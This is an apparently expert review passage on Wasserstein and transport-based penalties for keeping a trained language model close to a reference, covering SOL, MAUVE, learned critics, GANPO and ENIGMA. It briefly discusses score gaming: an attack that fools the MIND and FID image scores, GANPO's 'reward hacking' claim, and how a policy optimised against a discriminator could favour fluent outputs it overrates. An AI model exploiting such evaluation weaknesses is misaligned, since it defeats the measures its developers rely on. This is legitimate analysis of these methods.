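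To test how SOL responds to lost variety, Kornhardt and colleagues replaced a growing share of 3,000 real texts with copies of a single text. SOL rose sharply, while generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the texts are to another language model, improved from 14.1 to 8.9. The average entropy of the tokens within each text hardly changed. A second test covered missing and new topics, using an equal mixture of world and sports news as the reference. SOL rose steadily both when they removed the sports articles and when they added business and science articles.

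For all four language models used as encoders, SOL also rose steadily with the share of shuffled words and with the number of copies of a fixed marker inserted into the text. With NeoBERT as the encoder, however, the score fell by 6% when the rate of inserted markers rose from 20% to 50%, so a penalty based on that encoder would have been smaller for the more corrupted text.

### Comparison with MAUVE and human judgements

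The usual alternative for comparing sets of texts is MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021. It turns each text into one vector, normally the last hidden state of GPT-2 Large, and groups the vectors from both sets into clusters. It then calculates what share of each set's texts falls into each cluster and computes the KL divergence of each set's shares from mixtures of the two. Varying the mixture traces a curve, and the score is the area under it. A score of 1 means the two sets have identical shares.

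The MAUVE score depends on the number of clusters. The standard choice is a tenth of the sample size, so a cluster contains about ten texts from each set however large the sample is, and larger samples don't make the count in each cluster more reliable. Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score had still not stabilized at 5,000 texts.

MAUVE can also saturate. With mean pooling instead of the last hidden state, it fell from 0.97 to 0.06 when the rate of inserted markers reached 10%, leaving almost no room to fall further. With the last hidden state, it fell more gradually but depended heavily on how texts ended. Removing the last eight tokens of every text reduced the gap between two versions of the diffusion model ELF from 0.168 to 0.024.

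Another experiment, on the diffusion model DUO, gave less clear results. Kornhardt and colleagues reweighted the generated texts so that their final tokens were as frequent as in real text. With greedy sampling in the last step, MAUVE rose 20%, from 0.49 to 0.59. They write that SOL changed by less than 0.3%, but their table shows an increase of 6%. With ordinary sampling, SOL was more sensitive than MAUVE, changing by 4% in the table compared with 1%.

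Kornhardt and colleagues compare the scores with human judgements of eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. People had chosen the more human-like, interesting or sensible of two continuations, and a statistical model turned their choices into a ranking for each criterion. The paper reports each score's rank correlation with the human rankings, after shifting the scores within their random variation to make the correlation as low as possible. With Dream-7B as the encoder and texts of up to 256 tokens, the length people had seen, the correlations for human-like, interesting and sensible were 0.98, 0.86 and 0.98 for SOL and 0.90, 0.69 and 0.88 for MAUVE. SOL was also ahead on all three with GPT-2 Large as the encoder. With OLMo-2-1B, MAUVE was slightly ahead on interesting, 0.79 to 0.76.

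With only eight items, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.98, so some of these differences amount to a few swaps. Kornhardt and colleagues also had to generate new continuations because the original set seemed incomplete, so the scores were computed on different texts from those that people judged. The results favour SOL but are modest evidence that it measures quality better.

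### MIND and an attack on the score

The Monge Inception Distance (*MIND*; Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sorting method to images. It is the squared sliced W2 between image embeddings, multiplied by 3d, where d is the number of embedding coordinates (2,048). The factor d corrects for dimension, and the 3 brings the values close to the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard score for generated images. FID is the squared W2 between Gaussian distributions fitted to the two sets of embeddings.

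MIND reliably separated generated images from real ones with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND worked almost as well with 100 directions as with 1,000, but 10 were clearly too few. It ranked five stages of a model's training about as well as a simpler score that compares only the mean and standard deviation along each direction, so the finer information from sorting added little in that test.

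These experiments, like those on SOL, evaluate finished models, so they do not show what happens when a model trains against the score, as a policy would under a penalty. The closest evidence is an attack by Berthet and colleagues. They started with 4,096 copies of one image and altered each copy to bring the mean and covariance of the embeddings close to those of real images. FID fell to 11% of its original value and MIND to 31%, although every copy still looked like the original. The target embeddings lay on axes around the mean, like those of the policy with 2,000 answers, whose sliced distance is almost at the noise floor. The attack adjusted pixels directly, so it shows that poor outputs can have low scores, but not how easily a generator would learn to produce them.

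## Estimating the distance with a learned critic

A random projection can miss a change that a well-chosen scoring function would reveal. Critic-based estimators train a neural network, the critic, to be such a function. They use the dual form of W1, which defines the distance as the largest gap in average score that a permitted function can produce between the two distributions. Training raises the critic's scores for reference responses and lowers them for policy responses. The estimate is the difference between the two average scores.

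The method comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator is perfect, the original GAN minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou point out in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) that when two distributions do not overlap, this divergence doesn't measure how far apart they are. For two parallel line segments, it has the same value at every nonzero separation, whereas W1 equals the separation. They therefore replaced the discriminator with a critic that approximates W1.

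### Training the critic

For a fixed policy and reference, the procedure is:

1. Draw a batch of responses from each model and embed them.
2. Subtract the average score of the policy responses from the average score of the reference responses.
3. Adjust the critic's weights to increase this gap, while limiting how fast the scores can change.
4. Repeat with new batches until the gap stops growing.
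5. Compute the gap on responses that played no part in the training.

Arjovsky and colleagues use batches of 64 and take five critic steps per generator update. With an ordinary critic, the computation per step grows linearly with the number of responses, and there is no table of n² costs to store.

The limit in step 3 is the difficult part. Doubling every score doubles the gap, so without the limit the gap can grow indefinitely. A function is K-Lipschitz if the scores of two texts never differ by more than K times the ground cost between them. The dual form requires K = 1. For any other K, the largest possible gap is K × W1.

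### Weight clipping, gradient penalties and the c-transform

Arjovsky and colleagues limit the critic by clipping its weights. After every step, they reset any weight outside the range −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearer limit. This guarantees that the critic is K-Lipschitz for some K, but K depends on the architecture and is usually unknown, so even a perfectly trained critic gives W1 only up to an unknown factor. If the critic is a weighted sum of 1,280 embedding coordinates, K is 0.01 × √1,280, or about 0.36. In a deeper network, each layer that connects w units to w others can multiply the slope by at most 0.01 × w. Ten such layers of width 50 shrink the slope at least a thousandfold, while ten of width 200 can enlarge it a thousandfold.

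Arjovsky and colleagues themselves call clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) trained 12-layer critics with clipping thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at every threshold. On toy datasets, clipped critics also learned very simple functions that ignored the finer shape of the data. Such a critic might detect a shift in the average response but miss a policy that replaces moderate opinions with two opposite ones.

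Gulrajani and colleagues instead add a gradient penalty. Their critic maximises

average reference score − average policy score − λ × average of (slope − 1)²,

where the slope is the length of the gradient of the critic's score with respect to its input. They measure it at random points on straight lines between a policy sample and a reference sample, and set λ = 10. The idea comes from a property of the optimal critic, which has slope 1 along any line joining two points that the best transport plan pairs. Since the best plan is unknown, they use random pairs. The dual form only forbids slopes above 1, and *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) penalises only those. It reports more stable training and less sensitivity to λ.

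A gradient penalty constrains the critic only at the sampled points, and *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) notes that this leaves large parts of the space unchecked. When text embeddings have length 1, most of the sampled points also can't be the embedding of any response, because they lie between two embeddings and are shorter than 1. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular embeddings has length 0.71.

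The penalty also permits some excess slope, because raising the slope slightly above 1 increases the gap by more than it increases the penalty. Suppose each model always gives the same answer, and the two answers are a distance D apart. For a critic with slope s between them, the objective is sD − λ(s − 1)², which is largest at s = 1 + D/(2λ). The gap is then D + D²/(2λ) instead of D. At λ = 10, this gives 1.05 for a true distance of 1, but 75 for a true distance of 30. The error therefore depends on the scale of the embeddings. If they have length 1, D is at most 2, so the error in this example is at most 10% at λ = 10.

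Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. In principle, this limits the critic's slope everywhere. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, report the criticism that it also makes the network less expressive.

The c-transform avoids limiting the critic at all. It uses the version of the dual form with two functions. The critic f scores the reference responses, and the second function follows from it:

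f^c(y) = the smallest value of c(x, y) − f(x) over the reference responses x in the batch.

By construction, f(x) + f^c(y) is at most c(x, y) for every pair in the batch, as the dual form requires. The estimate is the average of f over the reference responses plus the average of f^c over the policy responses, and it never exceeds the plug-in estimate for the same batch. However, this method again requires the table of n² costs.

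The constraint holds only within the batch. The minimum over all possible reference responses would be lower, so the batch estimate tends to be too high. For example, if an untrained critic scores every text 0, the estimate is the average distance from each policy response to the nearest reference response in the batch. In the earlier example of a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with 1,000 responses from each model, this average is 1.34 even when the policy is a perfect copy of the reference. The c-transform therefore has the same noise floor as the plug-in estimate.

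### A lower bound on fresh samples

Unlike the plug-in estimate, an ordinary critic that obeys the limit has a gap on fresh responses that averages at most W1. This is because the trained critic is a single fixed function that the dual form permits, and W1 is the maximum average gap over all such functions. Poor training can only lower the average. The gap from one sample may still exceed W1 by chance, but not by much. For embeddings of length 1, the scores span at most 2, so with 1,000 fresh responses from each model the standard deviation of the gap is at most 0.045, in any number of dimensions.

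W1 therefore lies between the critic's average gap on fresh samples and the average plug-in estimate. These averages can be far apart. For the perfect copy in the sphere example, they are 0 and at least 1.34.

The guarantee no longer holds if the gap is measured on the critic's training samples. Suppose the two identical yes-or-no models each answer 100 times. A critic trained on these answers learns which model happened to answer "no" more often, and its gap on the same answers averages 0.056, the plug-in estimate's noise floor. On 100 new answers from each model, either model is equally likely to answer "no" more often, so the gap averages zero. In the sphere example, a powerful enough critic could reach a gap of 1.34 or more on its training samples, even though the models are identical.

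If the critic is K-Lipschitz with K above 1, the gap on fresh samples is a lower bound on K × W1 but not necessarily on W1. Dividing the gap by K restores the bound, but that requires finding the critic's steepest slope anywhere, which a check at sampled points can miss.

The bound can also be loose. One policy in the sphere example had 2,000 equally likely answers on the coordinate axes, and the sliced distance hardly distinguished it from a perfect copy. A critic could score each text by its distance to the nearest policy answer in a training sample, and this score obeys the limit. A training sample of 1,000 responses contains about 39% of the answers, and the critic's gap on fresh responses then averages about 0.48. That gap clearly shows that the models differ, but it is well below the true W1 of about 1.3.

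*Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) explains why critics don't escape the curse of dimensionality. If the optimal critic were known, the error from n samples would fall as n^(−1/2), but learning that critic takes a huge number of samples. The sample-based lower bounds of Liang and of Niles-Weed and Rigollet also apply to critics trained on samples.

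Critics are especially useful when there is only one response per prompt, because the plug-in estimate's bias then doesn't shrink with more prompts. A critic can read the prompt together with the response. If it satisfies the limit for any two responses to the same prompt, its expected gap on fresh data is at most the mean W1 per prompt, even with one response from each model. In the capitals example, a critic that scores a correct capital 1 and a wrong one 0 gives a gap of 1, which is the true distance, but it has to learn that rule from other prompts. The lower bound also holds for a critic trained on an earlier version of the policy, although it may loosen as the policy changes.

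### How accurate critics have been

The main tests of accuracy date from 2019 to 2022 and use images or synthetic data. In *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019) compared critics with exact solutions on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and CelebA (faces). In one test, they took two sets of 512 images from each dataset, trained each critic for 500 steps and evaluated it on the same images.

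| Collection | Exact W1 | c-transform | Gradient penalty | Weight clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.65 | 12.64 | 4.21 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.78 | 24.77 | 11.10 | 4.00 |
| CelebA | 43.07 | 43.06 | 28.17 | 20.93 |

The c-transform was almost exact here, but the distances it estimated were between finite sets, so they include chance differences between those sets. When Mallasto and colleagues used batches of 64 from the same CIFAR-10 sets for training and evaluation, the c-transform returned 26.21, above the exact 24.78. In a longer run on CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and clipping had not fully converged after 15,000 steps.

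Another of their tests evaluated the critics on fresh batches. They split each collection in two, trained on 500 pairs of batches of 64 images, and compared the critics' estimates with the exact distance between each of 100 new pairs of batches. On CIFAR-10, with a simple network, the average error was 1.53 for the c-transform and 27.14 for the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty's error is probably close to the whole distance. But if the split was random, both halves represent the same distribution, and a critic that obeys the limit should return about zero on fresh batches. In that case, the test uses the plug-in estimate's noise floor as the correct answer.

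Stanczuk and colleagues trained a critic for much longer, taking 300,000 steps with a gradient penalty on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With batches of 64, the critic saw each image about 1,900 times. They then divided the difference between its mean scores on the two sets by the steepest slope they found at the sampled points. This normalised estimate was about a tenth of the exact W1 between the sets, which was 41.21. Changing the penalty weight λ, the batch size, the learning rate and the architecture did not fix the underestimate.

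Part of this failure may come from the normalisation, since a single steep spot in the critic lowers the whole estimate. Both sets also came from the same collection, so much of the 41.21 may come from accidental differences between individual images, which a useful penalty should ignore. But the result still shows that the critic's loss can't be taken as an accurate W1, even between two fixed sets. In a simpler test, Stanczuk and colleagues trained a generator to match eight clusters of points in a plane. After training, W1 was 6.92 times the normalised loss.

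Korotin and colleagues avoided the noise floor by constructing pairs of distributions whose W1 distance is known. They defined a function u as the lowest of several funnels at each point, where each funnel is the distance from a centre plus a constant. This function has slope 1 almost everywhere. They then moved each sample along a straight line on which u changes by exactly the distance moved, so the average distance moved equals the gap between the two distributions' averages of u. No permitted function can have a gap larger than the average distance moved under any plan, so both this plan and u are optimal, and W1 is the average distance moved under this plan.

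They tested ten neural methods and the plug-in estimate. The table shows some results for two pairs built from generated CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates each. The cosine measures how closely the direction of each method's gradient matches that of the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Estimate (true W1 29.66) | Cosine | Estimate (true W1 18.82) | Cosine |
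|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | far above 100 | 0.25 | far above 100 | 0.33 |
| Gradient penalty | 66.25 | 0.94 | 36.16 | 0.92 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20.44 | 0.36 | 13.26 | 0.35 |
| Batch c-transform | 15.90 | 0.59 | 4.21 | 0.38 |
| Later batch c-transform | 35.26 | 0.50 | 24.36 | 0.09 |
| Learned transport map | 24.29 | 0.95 | 23.46 | 0.91 |
| Plug-in estimate | 31.16 | 0.78 | 25.34 | 0.55 |

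Every method overestimated W1 on some pairs and underestimated it on others, usually by a wide margin, and Korotin and colleagues conclude that none is a precise estimator. The low values for the batch c-transform don't contradict Mallasto and colleagues, because Korotin and colleagues evaluated f as an ordinary critic, without the transform. Spectral normalisation returned 78.77 on a pair of face distributions whose true W1 was 29.78. A critic within the Lipschitz limit could not return such a high value, so this one must have exceeded the limit.

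The gradient penalty overestimates the distance by about as much as expected from a soft constraint. With the common setting λ = 10, the formula D + D²/(2λ) gives 74 and 37 for the two pairs in the table, and the measured values are 66 and 36. If Korotin and colleagues used this setting, most of the error comes from the penalty itself rather than from poor training.

### A poor value with a useful gradient

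A GAN updates its generator using the gradient of the critic's score at each generated image, which gives the direction to change the image. The update doesn't use the value of the estimated distance. On the second pair in the table, the gradient penalty's value is almost twice the true one, but its gradient points in nearly the right direction. The later version of the c-transform has a smaller error in the value, but its gradient is almost unrelated to the true one. In the hardest synthetic case, with 128 coordinates and 256 funnels, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients was 0.56 for the gradient penalty and −0.54 for the original batch c-transform, so following the c-transform's gradient would tend to increase the distance.

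Mallasto and colleagues found the same separation between accurate estimates and good images when they trained face generators for 50,000 steps. The c-transform estimated the distance between batches far more accurately than the gradient penalty did, but the generator trained with it produced blurry faces that looked like averages of several people. The gradient penalty produced the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues trace the blur partly to the batch distance itself. A batch of images at the centres of clusters is closer to the data, on average, than a batch of real images. Minimising an accurate estimate of that distance therefore pulls the generator towards the centres, just as a plug-in penalty with few samples favours a policy that repeats its most central answers.

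*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) shows that training the critic on finite data biases the generator's gradients relative to those of the best possible critic, even though the gradients are correct on average for a fixed critic.

For a language model, whether the estimated distance needs to be accurate depends on how it is used. If all the critic's slopes are 2.5 times too steep, the differences between its scores are 2.5 times too large, and dividing the penalty weight β by 2.5 compensates. If some slopes are far steeper than others, the error can't be corrected this way. A developer who wants to stop training at a set distance also needs an accurate estimate. Gradients measured on images are only indirect evidence for language models, because a response consists of discrete tokens and can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Gulrajani and colleagues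 trained a critic on 32-character texts, but their generator produced vectors for all the characters at once, so gradients could flow through them.

### GANPO's discriminators on hidden states

If the penalty compares next-token distributions, the probabilities are known, so there is no need to train a critic. Na and colleagues compute the smoothed dual potentials with Sinkhorn iterations. Hidden states have no such probabilities, so Jiang and colleagues use discriminators in GANPO (generative adversarial network preference optimisation), published in early 2026. GANPO adds a penalty to methods that learn from stored pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Jiang and colleagues add it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which includes an implicit KL penalty, and to SimPO, a simpler method without a reference model.

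The policy and the reference policy both read the stored responses. One discriminator compares their final hidden states for the chosen responses, and another does so for the rejected ones. Each is a small transformer that reads the states at all positions, averages its outputs and returns a score C. The divergence behind the penalty is

log 4 + max over C of ( E_reference[log σ(C − m_policy)] + E_policy[log σ(m_reference − C)] ),

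where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and m_policy and m_reference are the average scores for each model's states. A constant score makes both averages log ½, so the total is 0. If some score separates the two sets of states completely, the total approaches its maximum of log 4, or 1.39.

Unlike a Wasserstein distance, this divergence has no ground cost, and it can reach the same maximum for two non-overlapping sets of states whether they are close together or far apart. Jiang and colleagues apply spectral normalisation to the discriminator's first and last layers but not to the transformer layers between them, so its slope has no guaranteed limit. They also train the discriminators on a second task. The first discriminator, for example, is trained to score the policy's states for chosen responses above the reference's states for rejected ones, so the discriminators learn about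 preferences as well as the difference between the models.

GANPO also never compares what the two models generate. If the policy starts producing a kind of answer that the dataset does not contain, the discriminators never receive it during training. A change to the output layer can also alter token probabilities without changing the final hidden states.

Jiang and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma2-2B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. They evaluated them with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares each model's responses with a baseline model's. The second win rate in each cell corrects for response length.

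| Model and method | Without GANPO (%) | With GANPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, DPO | 22.76 / 27.79 | 24.17 / 29.69 |
| Gemma2-2B, SimPO | 30.66 / 36.03 | 31.37 / 36.74 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 33.90 / 32.34 | 35.23 / 33.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 44.09 / 48.31 | 46.11 / 50.48 |

GANPO did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, and response lengths hardly changed. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the gains in the uncorrected win rate amount to 6 to 16 prompts. The results have no error bars. On four other tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and factuality, Gemma's scores with GANPO were within 0.4 points of those with DPO alone. GANPO increased DPO training time by about 4% for Gemma and 5% for Llama. For SimPO the increases were 50% and 34%, probably in part because SimPO alone does not run a reference model.

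With Gemma and DPO, only the transformer discriminator improved the length-corrected win rate, raising it from 27.79% without a discriminator to 29.69%. A simple feed-forward network gave 27.52%, and a fixed squared-error comparison gave 27.03%. The gain therefore seems to depend on processing the sequence of states.

GANPO's advantage over DPO grew when Jiang and colleagues sampled responses at higher temperatures, which make token choice more random. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, DPO's accuracy fell by nearly 20% between temperatures 0 and 1, while GANPO's fell less. This fits their view that the penalty preserves the structure of the reference's hidden states, although they did not test that explanation separately.

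They also compared the discriminator with a reward model trained from Gemma on the same preference data. Both scored responses sampled at high temperatures, and a stronger reward model's scores served as the standard. At temperature 1.5, the correlation with the standard was 0.59 for the discriminator and 0.14 for the Gemma reward model. At temperature 2.0, the correlations were 0.52 and −0.50.

Jiang and colleagues describe the reward model's failure as reward hacking, but no policy was maximising either score in this test. They drew one response at random from a pool of 1,024. The sampling temperature made the responses unusual, and many were probably incoherent. A discriminator trained on ordinary responses may easily recognise incoherent ones. Optimising a policy against the discriminator would favour fluent responses that the discriminator scores too highly, and random sampling rarely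 produces those.

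## Turning an estimated distance into a training signal

The estimators described so far return one number for two distributions, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each sampled response. The distance depends on how probable each response is and on where its embedding lies, so a developer can either penalize each response for the effect of its probability on the distance, or differentiate through the embeddings and move them.

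### The dual potential as a charge

If the policy produces response y with probability p(y) and y has reward r(y), the expected reward is Σ p(y) r(y), and its derivative with respect to p(y) is r(y). Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient of the expected reward by sampling a response and multiplying its reward by the gradient of its log-probability. The same method works for any smooth function of the policy's probabilities if the function's derivative with respect to p(y) replaces the reward.

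For a transport distance, that derivative comes from the dual form with two functions. If q(z) is the reference's probability of response z, then

distance(p, q) = max over f and g of ( Σ p(y) f(y) + Σ q(z) g(z) ), with f(y) + g(z) ≤ c(y, z).

Changing p changes the first sum directly and also changes which f and g are best. Because f and g already maximise the expression, small adjustments to them have no first-order effect on its value, by the envelope theorem. The derivative with respect to p(y) is therefore the dual potential f(y), and training can subtract β f(y) from the reward of each sampled response. Na and colleagues do this for next-token distributions, penalising each sampled token by β times its potential at that position.

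The earlier example with "cat", "kitten" and "table" shows how these penalties differ from a KL penalty. In that example, the policy has moved probability from "cat" to both other words, and W1 is 0.20.

| | Reference | Policy | Transport potential | KL log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.59 |
| kitten | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| table | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.39 |

Moving another 0.01 of probability from "cat" to "table" raises W1 by 0.01, and moving it to "kitten" raises W1 by 0.002. KL rises more for the move to "kitten" than for the move to "table", because the probability of "kitten" has grown by a larger factor. The log-ratio is much easier to obtain, since it depends only on the sampled response.

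### What the potential leaves open

Adding a constant to f and subtracting it from g leaves the dual form unchanged, so the potential is defined only up to a constant. This constant is harmless for a single distribution, because the probabilities sum to 1 and a penalty that is equal for all responses cannot favour any of them. Na and colleagues therefore ignore it. But a token-level penalty has a separate constant at each position, so longer responses accumulate more of them. Adding 1 to every potential would penalise a 200-token response by 100β more than a 100-token response, which would train the policy to write shorter responses.

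For W1, subtracting the reference's average potential at each position fixes the problem. In the example, that average is 0.06, so the penalties become −0.06, 0.14 and 0.94. Their average under the policy is 0.20, which equals the distance, so earlier tokens are penalized correctly for leading to positions where the models differ.

The potential is also valid only near the current policy. Suppose the reference answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and the policy with probability 0.6, and the answers are a distance of 1 apart. The potential is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the reward is the same for both answers and the developer keeps subtracting this potential from it without recomputing it, training lowers the policy's probability of "yes" past 0.5 until the policy always answers "no". A recomputed potential would change sign at 0.5. Na and colleagues write the objective as the reward minus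 the potential, plus a term that is constant with respect to the policy, but that term can be treated as constant only when computing the gradient at the current policy.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so every permitted function produces a gap of zero and is an optimal potential for W1. Smoothing removes the ambiguity, apart from an additive constant. However, the smoothed transport cost alone is not generally smallest when the policy equals the reference. The version that Na and colleagues use is smallest at a blurred copy of the reference, in which each token shares some of its probability with its neighbours. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by using as its penalty the potential for transport from the policy to the reference, minus the potential for transport from the policy to itself. The two potentials cancel when the models are identical.

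The dual problem in Na and colleagues implies that the potential is (1/λ) log u, where u is the Sinkhorn scaling vector, but they print it with a minus sign. With the printed sign, the tokens that the policy overuses would tend to get the lowest penalties, which would turn the penalty into a reward. A developer can check the sign on a two-word example before training.

### Scores from one-dimensional transport

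In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) derive a score for each response from one-dimensional optimal transport. A cost model rates how harmful each response is, and they compare the distributions of these ratings under the policy and the reference. They sum the gaps at the quantiles where the policy's rating is lower (safer). Adding the gaps where it is higher as well would give W1. Training raises the sum towards a target of 10, while a separate KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. The paper therefore tests a way to differentiate a transport cost, but not the use of that cost as a penalty.

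The gradient depends on how the transport cost changes when a quantile moves and on how the quantile moves when the policy's probabilities change. Making a response with a low rating more probable lowers every quantile above that rating, so the response receives a bonus for each of those quantiles. The exact formula divides each bonus by the density of ratings at that quantile. Chittepu and colleagues drop the density because they do not know it.

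This approximation discards the distance information that the ground cost is meant to provide. If the policy is safer at every quantile and all quantiles have equal weight, the exact bonus falls in proportion to the rating, as the dual potential would. Without the density, the bonus is the share of the policy's responses with an equal or higher rating, so it depends only on rank. The worst response gets the same bonus whether its rating is slightly or much higher than the next one.

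Chittepu and colleagues sample two responses per prompt and pool the ratings from all graphics cards before computing quantiles. Pooling suits a limit on the overall distribution of harm, but a penalty on the distance for each prompt needs a separate comparison for each prompt. The cost model they had trained against classified their models' responses as safe for between 88% and 97% of prompts, depending on how they weighted the quantiles, compared with 93% for a method that limits only the average rating. Because the same cost model was used for training and evaluation, these figures are better evidence that the gradient can be optimised than that the responses are safe.

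### Moving hidden states instead of probabilities

The second option keeps the texts fixed and changes their embeddings. The derivative of the distance with respect to an embedding's position depends on the slope of the potential at that position, and backpropagation uses this derivative to compute gradients for the model's weights. Image generators learn this way. With text, the gradient can pass through the hidden states that the model computes while reading the tokens, though it cannot change the tokens themselves because they are discrete.

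Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *ENIGMA*, published in October 2025, use this option to train Gemma-3 1B. They train adapters, small sets of added weights, so switching the adapters off recovers the reference. Their transport term works as follows:

1. Sample four responses per prompt from the policy.
2. Average the last-layer hidden states over each response's tokens and scale the result to length 1, once with the adapters on and once with them off.
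3. Compute the Sinkhorn divergence between the two sets of vectors, using at most 512 responses.
4. After the first 200 training steps, add 0.01 times the divergence to the loss.

They set the "blur" parameter of GeomLoss, their transport software, to 0.12. With squared costs, ε is the square of that number, about 0.014.

This term contains no log-probabilities, so it affects which texts the policy samples only indirectly, through the weights shared by the hidden states and the output. A policy could begin giving the same answer every time without raising the divergence, as long as it represented that answer as the reference does. The divergence also does not depend on which response each vector came from, so swapping the representations of two responses would leave it unchanged, but would change a simple squared difference computed for each response.

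Measurements by Seneque and colleagues show that a larger change in hidden states can accompany a much smaller change in output. They trained two versions that differed only in the written principles used. After 2,000 steps, the transport value, which measures movement in hidden states, was 0.036 for the first version and 0.064 for the second. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's and the reference's last-token distributions was 0.149 for the first and 0.008 for the second.

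The benchmark results don't show what the transport term contributed. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the two versions scored 0.50 and 0.24, while the original model scored 0.38. Comparison runs without the transport term also lacked ENIGMA's contrastive training on principles, so they don't separate the effects of the two. At a weight of 0.01, the transport values above add less than 0.001 to the loss. Seneque and colleagues use no KL penalty because they found that combining it with the transport term made training less stable.

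### Small batches have a different minimum

Training code estimates a whole-response distance from small batches, and averaging over many batches does not remove the error. *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein* (Fatras, Zine and colleagues, 2019) shows that this average and its gradients are unbiased estimates of the expected distance between batches. That expected value stays above zero even when the two distributions are identical, so it is not a true distance. Averaging more batches estimates it more precisely, but only larger batches bring it closer to the distance between the models. *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* cites a proof that, for generative models, the best model under the batch loss converges to the best model under the true distance as the batch size grows.

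Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, show how far apart the two can be with only two outcomes. Suppose the reference answers "yes" with probability 0.6, the policy answers "yes" with probability θ, and the answers are a distance of 1 apart. The developer knows θ but draws only one reference answer. If it is "yes", the estimated distance is 1 − θ, and otherwise it is θ. The average estimate is

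0.6 × (1 − θ) + 0.4 × θ = 0.6 − 0.2θ.

It is 0.48 for a perfect copy of the reference and 0.40 for a policy that always answers "yes", so training a policy to minimize it would remove the "no" answers.

With more draws, the average estimate is lowest when θ equals the median share of "yes" answers in the reference sample, shown in the third column of the table. The last column covers the usual case for whole responses, where the policy is sampled as often as the reference.

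| Reference's probability of "yes" | Draws | Best θ, policy known exactly | Best θ, policy also sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The danger is greatest for rare answers. If the reference gives one of the two answers with a small probability s, the policy with the lowest average estimate never gives that answer unless each model is sampled at least about 0.69/s times. For an answer with a probability of 1%, that is about 69 draws from each model per prompt.

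Bellemare and colleagues may have seen the same effect in images. They trained models to complete a face from its left half, using data with only one correct right half for each left half. A Wasserstein GAN produced almost the same completion every time, while a version based on the energy distance produced varied hairstyles and backgrounds. They suggest that the sampling bias explains the difference, although the two models also used different critics.

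Bellemare and colleagues prove that the energy distance has unbiased sample gradients, as KL does. The penalty for a response is twice its average distance to reference responses minus twice its average distance to other policy responses. Two policy responses and one reference response per prompt are enough for an unbiased estimate of this penalty. In the two-answer example, the energy distance is 2(θ − 0.6)², which is smallest at the correct value, θ = 0.6. Bellemare and colleagues consider this kind of distance strictly better than the Wasserstein distance for machine learning, but a penalty based on it lacks W1's guarantee about quality.

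### Choosing the settings

**Batch size and draws per prompt.** For whole responses, the number of draws per prompt matters more than the total batch size. Several draws per prompt also let the training code subtract the group's average reward, as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does, which removes the constant in a whole-response potential. Some versions, including the one in ENIGMA, then divide by the group's standard deviation. If all responses to a prompt get the same reward before the penalty, only their penalties differ, and the division cancels the penalty's weight, β. Even a tiny β then produces a full-sized training signal, which may be mostly sampling noise. Adding the penalty after the division avoids this.

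Like an outdated critic, an exact potential computed for an earlier policy can underestimate how much the distance has grown but can't overestimate it. For embeddings of length 1, the error is at most four times the total variation between the current policy and the earlier one. If 1% of the probability has moved, the error is at most 0.04. A developer can estimate the total variation from the two policies' probabilities and recompute the potential when the bound becomes too large.

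Each refresh also has to run long enough. Na and colleagues found that cutting the Sinkhorn iterations from ten to five sharply reduced the quality of the trained model, while raising them to thirty gave no further benefit. Stanczuk and colleagues point out that the theory behind critics assumes the best possible critic after every generator update, which training does not achieve. Bellemare and colleagues found that a Wasserstein GAN did particularly badly with only one critic update per generator update. Na and colleagues also tried a critic in preliminary tests and found that it restrained the policy too weakly. A KL penalty needs no refresh because its log-ratio is computed from the current probabilities.

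The weight β on a transport penalty must be chosen again for each encoder, and Na and colleagues choose theirs by grid search. A reasonable way to start that search is to compare how much rewards and potentials vary among responses to the same prompt.

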